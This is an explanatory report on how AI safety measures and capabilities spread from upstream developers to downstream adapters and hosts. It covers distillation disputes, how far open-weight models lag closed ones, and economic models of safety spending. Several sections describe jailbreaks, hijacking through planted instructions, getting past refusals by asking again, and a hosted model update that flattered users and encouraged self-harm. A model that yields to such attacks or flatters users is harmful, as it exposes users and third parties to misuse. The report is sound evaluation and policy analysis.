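# How safety tools and capabilities spread through the AI supply chain

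## How models and safety tools reach downstream developers

The AI supply chain is the sequence of developers, modifiers, hosts and application builders through which an AI model reaches its users. Most companies that sell an AI product use a model that another organisation trained. They rent access to it over the internet or download it and run it themselves, often after modifying it. The organisation that trains the original model is the upstream developer, and anyone who modifies it, hosts it or builds a product on it is a downstream developer.

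To make their models less dangerous, upstream developers usually train them to decline certain requests, test what they can do, write up the results and watch for misuse. A downstream developer can receive the model but not all of that work.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI activities. They used more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations. Although the path of a single model can fairly be called a chain, the whole is more of a network, since a firm can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, and user data often flows back to the firms that train models.

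### One model's path

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. It sorts the organisations in the supply chain into model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. The coding model Composer 2 passed through all four roles.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its engineers compared candidate base models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how well they kept track of a program's state and how efficiently they ran. They chose Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its 1.04 trillion trained parameters, or weights, and run it.

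Moonshot, as the upstream developer, decided what data the model learned from and what behaviour its training rewarded. Cursor, as the adapter, got the weights and could change all of them. It first trained the model further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the weights towards the attempts that score well. Cursor scored attempts on correctness, and added rewards for coding style and communication and penalties for clumsy use of tools. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports an estimate from Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base. Any safety behaviour from Moonshot's training was also subject to Cursor's further training, because it is not stored separately in the weights.

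The host was Fireworks AI, which runs models on its own machines for other companies. After each training step, Cursor uploaded the changes to the weights, and Fireworks' machines fetched them and ran the updated model on new tasks. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Such a host can see the requests it processes and can turn a customer away, but it can't control what the model has learned.

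Cursor was also the application builder. It decides which tools the model can use, what standing instructions the model gets, who can open an account and what the company logs. Users see only the finished product, and Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch. It confirmed the model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi and asked, so for a short while a careful customer could not have known whose safety documents to look up.

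When the upstream developer keeps the weights, it can also keep its own safeguards around models that downstream firms customise. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning through a provider's own service, where the provider supplies the model and computing power, the downstream firm supplies specialised data and expertise, and the result runs as a hosted service. When Cursor tested OpenAI's hosted models for comparison, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the benchmark tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored each blocked task as zero.

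A hosted service also divides control over the model's instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model provider sets baseline rules, the application developer adds instructions for its product, and the user's requests come last, with no party able to fully see the others' constraints. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model independently also writes the baseline rules.

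Many models are now available both through cloud services and as downloadable weights. When Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on 1 December, customers could use it through Amazon's cloud service or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Two days later, the price tracker *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, including Amazon. Each provider can monitor only the traffic on its own machines, so no one can monitor all of it.

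### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its simplest form, the developer collects example prompts, each paired with a desired answer. For each token (a word or part of one) in the answer, the model assigns a probability, p, to that token coming next. The training program adds up −log p over the whole answer, which gives a large total when the model gave the answer a low probability, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the dataset until the model produces the desired kind of answer by itself.

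That sum covers only the examples in the dataset. If the upstream developer trained the model to refuse requests for help with poisons, and the new dataset contains only tax questions, nothing in the sum rewards keeping those refusals. They may still survive if the updates happen not to change them. A downstream developer can mix in examples of good refusals to make this more likely, or train against the refusals to try to remove them.

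Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The developer

1. gathers a set of prompts,
2. sends them to the teacher and saves its answers, often with the reasoning written out,
3. throws away answers that look wrong or useless, and
4. fine-tunes the student on what remains.

This needs only the teacher's text, so it works through an ordinary paid service. With fuller access, the developer can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token the teacher picked. Cursor used this second method on a small scale in Composer 2. It trained extra layers to reproduce the main model's exact output probabilities. These layers predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model faster.

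What the student learns depends heavily on the prompts. A hundred thousand solved mathematics problems show plenty of the teacher's skill but probably include none of its refusals. If the developer includes dangerous requests, the refusals enter the dataset unless someone removes them as unhelpful at the third step. If the teacher has a safety filter around it, the student may learn to repeat the filter's standard apology, but the filter itself stays with the provider.

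### Where safety assets sit

A safety asset is anything people make to reduce harm from a model. Who can use it downstream depends largely on where it is located.

Some safety measures are built into a model's weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such measures in the gpt-oss models, which the company released for download in August 2025. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data. It also trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests and to resist attempts to persuade them to comply. Everyone who downloads the models gets both measures, whether or not they want them. Filtering leaves no refusal for a later developer to remove, though the developer can still try to teach the model the missing material.

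Other assets can accompany the model. The usual example is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a model's inputs or outputs as acceptable or harmful. A hosted provider can run one on every request, but whoever operates a downloaded model decides whether to use one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such external tools are valuable to release alongside open weights but trivial for users to disable. OpenAI wrote in its model card that some developers would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

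Model cards and evaluation reports are assets in the form of documents. A developer publishes a model card with a model to describe its uses, tests, limits and risks. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss reports an unusual test in which staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyber attacks. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI published this conclusion but did not share the altered models, the training system or most of the know-how behind the test.

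Like monitoring and account checks, know-how of that kind exists only in the organisation that runs a service. Such an organisation can also withdraw an update, as Casper and colleagues show with OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this for gpt-oss, because the copies are on other people's machines. Hosting services have some of this control. Partnership on AI points out that a host can monitor a model it runs for customers, but that monitoring may be infeasible for a model people download and run elsewhere. Hosts also rely on user accounts to punish violations, so they can reach people who upload models more easily than people who download them.

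### Three routes

A downstream developer can get an asset in three ways. The developer can inherit it as part of a model's weights, adopt it separately by installing, reading or paying for it, or imitate it by building something similar from another model's outputs or a published description.

| Safety asset | Where it sits | Inheritance | Separate adoption | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the weights | Yes | Only as a published training dataset | From a teacher's refusals or a published method |
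| Filtered training data | In the weights | Yes | If the upstream developer publishes the data or the filter | From a published method |
| Guard model | Beside the model | No | Yes | By training a new classifier on its labels |
| Safety evaluation | On paper, sometimes with test software | No | The report always, the test only if published | From the report's description of the method |
| Model card | On paper | No | By linking to it or copying it | As a template for a new card |
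| Monitoring, account checks, staff expertise | In the organisation | No | By buying a hosted service or hiring people | In part, from published accounts |

Inheritance is the only route that requires no action by the downstream developer, and it works only for the two assets in the weights. Distillation does not use this route, because a student model starts from its own weights. Its training data contains whatever its own developer put in or left out, and it can acquire the teacher's cautious behavior only by imitation.

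### Five stages of uptake

"Available" can mean very little, so it helps to separate five stages: someone releases the asset; a downstream developer obtains it, integrates it into a working system, and keeps using it; and the asset is effective, meaning it reduces harm in that system.

Suppose a company builds a homework helper on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Meta offers a guard model, Llama Guard 4, as a separate download, and an engineer at the company downloads it. To use it, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains, the engineer has to put each message into a set template with a list of forbidden categories and send it to the guard model, which returns "safe" or "unsafe" and the categories at issue. The application then needs code that acts on the result. The engineer writes all this behind a setting that is off by default, intending to return to it later, but the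 product launches with the setting still off, so the guard model is on the company's server but does not check any pupils' messages.

A developer's starting point may affect whether an application includes safeguards. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Microsoft's catalogue page for one of the Llama models, states that Meta's own demonstration applications include Meta's safeguards by default. Engineers who start from the model weights alone, instead of copying a demonstration, have to add the safeguards themselves.

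If the company had switched the guard on, it might have dropped the guard a month later because pupils complained about slow replies, which would be a failure at the fourth stage. Or it might have kept the guard and served pupils who write in Turkish. Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English text and leaves testing in other languages to developers, so the guard could run on every message and still miss much of what it should catch.

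Safety training is part of a model's weights, so developers complete the early stages together when they obtain the model. Later changes to the model may still undo the training, or it may not work in the first place. Monitoring often doesn't reach even the first stage, because the organisation that does it hasn't released anything others could run.

Public data mostly record the second stage, and they record it poorly. *Models Download Stats* explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, by default a small configuration file, and includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents. A test program that reloads a guard model every night can therefore add 365 downloads in a year without protecting anyone, while a company that fetches the same model once and runs it on a million conversations may add one. Users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime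 decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* also discuss all-time counts that went down. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at more than three million downloads a month, which is good evidence of wide interest but little evidence of how many people run it or what safeguards they put around it. A guard model's count, which includes the homework company, has the same weakness.

### The question for each asset

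Technical, economic or informational obstacles can stop a safety asset at any of these stages among downstream developers. Fine-tuning may overwrite a model's refusals, and a monitoring system cannot observe a model on a laptop that never connects to it. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and needs a graphics processor. The homework company pays for that processor, while much of the harm the tool prevents would have fallen on other people. Developers may also not know that a tool exists, be unable to judge whether it works, or not know which model is underneath a product they have bought. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that users of AI services often can see little of what happens upstream, whether or not they pay.

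These obstacles are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a developer removes a guard model because it blocks too many innocent messages. The fault is technical, but it also loses the developer customers, and a better guard model may already exist that the developer has never heard of. A repository page would show only a model with no guard attached, whichever obstacle was responsible.

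## How open models compare with the leaders on capability and on safeguards

Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access. If capabilities spread through the supply chain more readily than safety assets do, open-weight models should be closer to the leading closed models in what they can do than in what they decline to do. Several organisations have measured both. Their findings on capability agree fairly well, but those on safeguards are patchier and depend heavily on what the testers asked and how they ran the models.

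### Measuring the lag

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its analysts took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

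The estimated lag depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. Benchmark scores are noisy, so the analysts recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This test is lenient towards the open model. When they instead required it to have the higher best estimate, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

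The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, borrows a method from exam design, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty is expected to solve it half the time. CAISI then compares the model's ability with the trend of leading American models over time. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, about eight months behind that trend. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of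 the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

Much of the difference between the four-month and eight-month estimates probably comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, which it selected before seeing results and which included unpublished ones, V4 Pro looked more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% against the newer GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of graduate science questions, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones. Its index also leaves out models that closed developers have not released, so four months is more likely to be too short than too long.

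For misuse, skill in cyber attacks matters more than the general average. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and just under seven months older on the networks. It was also cheaper to run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives similar gaps. The newest estimates, in Epoch AI's running list of its findings, *Open-weight models*, cover GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

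| Tester | Subject | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Leaders, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| UK AISI | Cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | General index | Leaders, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| UK AISI | Cyber | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
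| CAISI | General and cyber | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 general, 4 cyber |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Leaders, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Estimates that open models trail the leaders by "6 to 12 months" or "about a year" are mostly older or measure something else. In August 2025, for example, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

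Other methods give similar estimates. *How far behind are open models?* measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 reached one such threshold 4.3 months apart. However, the first model to reach a threshold has often done so partly by luck, and if testers run more closed models, luck will favour closed models.

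A lag in months also doesn't measure how far the leaders have advanced in that time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. By this measure, GLM-5.2, with 51 points on a widely used index, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points. Similarly, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills equal to those of a four-month-old Claude model, but GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

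### The distillation campaigns

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and American companies and officials say they do so partly by distilling American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that dominates the public argument about distillation.

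According to Anthropic, the companies bought access through resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Its staff linked the traffic to particular companies through IP addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched the public profiles of senior employees. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

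The prompts were mostly meant to elicit coding, tool use and reasoning. Some were used to make Claude write out the thinking behind an answer it had already given. Others were used to make it grade answers against a rubric, so that a student model could be trained on the grades by reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not describe anyone collecting Claude's refusals. The closest example it gives is a set of requests for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted for training its own models to steer away from censored topics.

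In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list, bringing it to six companies, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They wrote that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its newest open-weight model, Kimi K3. Three weeks later, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

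The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them came out later, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, according to Epoch's records. Neither could have contributed to the original V3, released in December 2024, or to R1, released in early 2025. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the mismatch may be careless drafting, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

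The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs Anthropic accused had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment for AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* in September. Moonshot did defend Kimi K3 in July, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that K3's gains came from original work on its architecture and that it was not a distilled copy of an existing model, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026).

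Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, argued that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to distil, train and launch a leading model in 15 days. Xia said that would deserve a Guinness World Record, in a reply quoted in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. However, the scores that yaroslavvb collected on 17 June already include Claude Fable 5, which roughly doubles the time available. A developer can also add a teacher model's answers in the last weeks of training, long after the expensive part has begun.

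China's Commerce Ministry rejected the September accusations as having no factual or legal basis. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use and said American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry had made a similar argument about Kimi K3 in July. The Georgetown research centre CSET translated that statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, and its introduction notes that the ministry denied the distillation while also arguing that it was widespread in both countries.

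The accusers stand to gain because they compete with cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic also used its February account to argue for controls on chip exports, on the grounds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as champions of the government's investigation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Their opponents have commercial interests too. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, Hugging Face distributes open models, and Meta released an open-weight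 model in August that it had trained partly by distillation.

Anthropic holds the logs and described its evidence in some detail, so the campaigns probably happened roughly as it reported. Huang denies that K3 is a copy, but Moonshot could still have used Claude's answers for part of the training. How much those answers contributed is far less certain. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence. 李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release, conceded that distillation alone could not have produced the model's performance.

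### Does imitation copy ability or style?

In 2023, many small teams fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly caught up with it. Gudibande and colleagues tested such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters liked the imitators' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but the imitators improved little on tasks that their training data did not cover. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but much less of its knowledge.

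That result concerned small models trained to copy finished answers. The developers accused in 2026 start from much larger models, collect written-out reasoning, and can use the teacher model to write and grade exercises. Imitating style alone would not bring an open model within months of the leading models on mathematics or simulated network attacks, where a program checks whether the attempt worked.

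Open-weight models may still be less capable than their benchmark scores suggest. UK AISI found a larger gap between open and closed models on long attacks than on short tasks. Commenting on this finding in *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, argues that open-weight models can look strong and still generalise less well than proprietary ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise describes closed models as more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks miss. Kimi K3 may be an example. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench by 32% to 24% but never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution on the target. The best closed models achieved it in 20 of 41 tasks on average. Distillation might be the reason, as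 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests, but less computing power or less training on security work would produce the same pattern.

### Tests of what open models refuse

Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as bioweapons development and cyber attacks. It gave no test results, and its fuller wording was a prediction that such models were unlikely to retain the safeguards. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned that distillation can strip out guardrails meant to keep a model's answers ideologically neutral, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Only Anthropic's claim concerns misuse, and government testers have since produced relevant evidence.

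The oldest of these tests showed the widest gap. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while doing a job for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models.

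The Commerce Secretary presented this evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and the government had ordered CAISI to assess Chinese models as rivals, which is a reason to treat the framing with care. But these political motives do not explain the difference between 94% and 8%. Openness alone does not explain it either, since gpt-oss, one of the four American models in the evaluation, is also open-weight.

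By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI put 30 plainly malicious cyber requests to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, first directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both ways, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 resisted automated attacks tailored to each model better than the other open-weight models did, but worse than the closed American ones.

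GLM-5.2's safeguards did much worse when requests didn't state a harmful purpose. CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, each lasting up to 300 turns, and it never refused to work on an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

Later models look similar on cyber work. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. It completed the full 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro had occasionally refused UK AISI's requests, mainly on reverse engineering, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.3 does not reliably refuse such work either. In October, Epoch researchers used it to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks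 before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Models with and without their filters

CAISI tested the safeguards of the American closed models as the public gets them, with the provider's classifiers switched on. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with nothing added. This is a fair comparison for a downstream developer choosing between a hosted American service and a self-hosted Chinese model. It is a poor way to judge whose safety training is better, because some of the difference on biology could come from filters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers.

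For the capability tests, by contrast, the testers switched those filters off to see the most the closed models could do. With the filters off, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps of the simulated network attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. But ordinary customers use the American models with the filters on, while someone who downloads K3 has access to its full tested capability, so the gap in usable attack capability may be smaller than the scores suggest.

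Hosting can also distort results the other way. Anzen Research, which independently audited Kimi K3, warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the hosting provider's behaviour as well as the model's. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers. CAISI's figures are still a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it only tried prompts and did not alter the weights to remove refusals.

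### Why a safeguard might be weak

The tests show that a safeguard is weak, but not why. The student model may have learned the teacher model's skills without its refusals. This is plausible because, according to Anthropic, the prompts heavily favoured coding and reasoning.

Z.ai may also not have tried to build strong safeguards into GLM-5.2. It reported no safeguard results of its own for the model, which suggests that safeguards were not a selling point. Yet GLM-5.2 consistently refuses openly malicious requests, and its training must have produced that behaviour. The model also builds exploits, which could be an oversight or a deliberate choice, since defenders need the same skill. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, of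 the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and thinks that attackers adapt faster than the hospitals they attack.

The developer may also have worked hard on restrictions that American testers don't count as safety. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was about as censored as Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, yet it complied with nearly every jailbroken request, so its weakness on misuse can't be due to DeepSeek being unable to shape what its models say. A Chinese evaluator with different priorities might score the American models badly on the same questions.

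These tests also lack a control group, because all the Chinese developers in them appear on the American agencies' list, leaving no undistilled Chinese model for comparison. The limited variation among the models does not support the idea that distillation removes safeguards. The agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than the DeepSeek and Kimi models that CAISI tested alongside it. Z.ai may have put more work into safety training. To separate the effects of distillation and safety training, researchers would have to train the same starting model with and without a teacher's answers and test both versions.

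## Economic models of who pays for safety

A developer may leave out an effective safeguard because it costs the company more than it brings in. Two recent papers model when profit-seeking firms in the AI supply chain would pay for safety under certain assumptions, and neither uses data from real firms.

### A simple adoption rule

A firm that cares only about profit should adopt a safety asset if

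(share of harm it bears × harm avoided) + effect on revenue > cost

Suppose a firm can buy a filter that costs $20,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of harm. The firm bears 10% of that harm, through refunds, legal claims and lost reputation, and other people bear the rest. If the filter does not affect sales, the firm would spend $20,000 to save $10,000, so it doesn't buy the filter, even though buying it would leave the firm and everyone else $80,000 better off in total. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality.

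The firm would break even if it bore 20% of the harm, or if the filter brought in $10,000 of extra revenue. If the filter blocked innocent messages and lost the firm $5,000 in sales, the firm would have to bear 25% of the harm to break even. Even a free guard model such as Llama Guard 4 costs money to install and run.

The calculation is different for protection that is already in a model's weights. Suppose the firm downloads an AI model whose safety training prevents the same $100,000 of harm. Keeping that training costs nothing, and losing it would cost the firm $10,000. The firm will keep it unless removing it brings in at least $10,000 more than the removal costs. So a firm that would never buy a safeguard may keep one it inherited, though it won't spend more than $10,000 to protect it from damage during fine-tuning.

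The share of harm that falls on the company itself varies a lot between safety measures. A filter that stops an airline's chatbot from promising refunds mainly protects the airline, while training a model to refuse to help with poisons mainly protects strangers. The model's developer may bear almost none of the harm from a poisoning, particularly if nobody can trace the attack to its model.

The rule is hard to disprove because outsiders can't see most of its terms. If a firm skips a filter, defenders of the rule can always say that the firm's share of the harm must have been small. A more detailed model is easier to test because it has to specify what the terms depend on.

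### When a provider can charge for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one upstream provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If a customer asks about cancelling a booking and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The players move in this order:

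1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, which Tsoy counts as the number of examples collected for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how many safety examples of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game from the last step backwards. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before fees, is

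a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much the remaining accidents add to it. The number of the firm's own examples is k, and the number of the provider's is n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit a firm's task less well than the firm's own. If ρ were 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider would help as much as 100 of the firm's. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents.

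In the main version of the model, only the downstream firms pay for accidents. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer system. A travel agency, for example, gains more from a chatbot that makes fewer expensive mistakes, and the provider gets part of that gain when the two bargain over the fee. One round of safety training also serves every customer, so the provider's return grows with the number of firms. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much in safety that the firms invest nothing themselves. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges per token, because per-token fees discourage use.

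The provider may still invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it pays the full cost of the training but gets only part of the gain. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each bargains separately, after the provider has already spent the money.

Each firm, meanwhile, has a target for the total amount of safety data:

k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

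where λ is the cost of collecting one example and A is how much profit the firm loses as its unit cost rises. If the provider's work falls short of the target, the firm makes up the difference. If the provider does more, the firm does less, but the total never falls.

In Tsoy's model, competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they were maximising their joint profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a firm gains about 2.3 times as much from cutting its own unit cost as the whole industry does.

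That comparison is with a coordinated industry, so it doesn't mean that adding competitors makes products safer. More rivals leave each firm with fewer sales, and so less to gain from avoiding accidents. In the same example, with β set to 1, increasing the number of firms from two to five lowers each firm's safety target by about 17%. The total can still rise in a large market, because the provider has more customers to sell safety to.

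Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider passes it back through higher fees and safety stays the same. Adding new liability encourages investment by making each avoidable accident more expensive, but also discourages it by lowering everyone's profits.

In an appendix, Tsoy adds open-weight models to the market. Firms that keep buying from the provider can now threaten to leave, so they pay lower fees, but nobody's investment in safety changes. A firm that uses the open-weight model instead gets only that model's baseline safety and pays for all the additional work to reach its own target. It ends up with less safety than a paying customer only if the provider would have gone beyond that target. Otherwise, the total is the same.

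This result depends on the assumption that developers who release open-weight models do no safety work beyond the baseline, since nobody pays for it. OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss suggests that some of these developers have reasons to invest in safety that the economic model leaves out, such as their reputation, the law or concern about misuse.

The bigger limitation is the narrow range of harms the model covers. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and looks at smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Harm to outsiders affects the firms' decisions only if it leads to fines or lost reputation. The analysis therefore suits a travel agency's chatbot much better than an open-weight model that a stranger retrains to write phishing emails. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes a product less useful, so it ignores customers who leave because the product refuses too many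 requests.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

If firms bear too little of the harm, a regulator could require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, such a requirement never reduces investment, although a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a requirement can do harm if it is low and applies only downstream.

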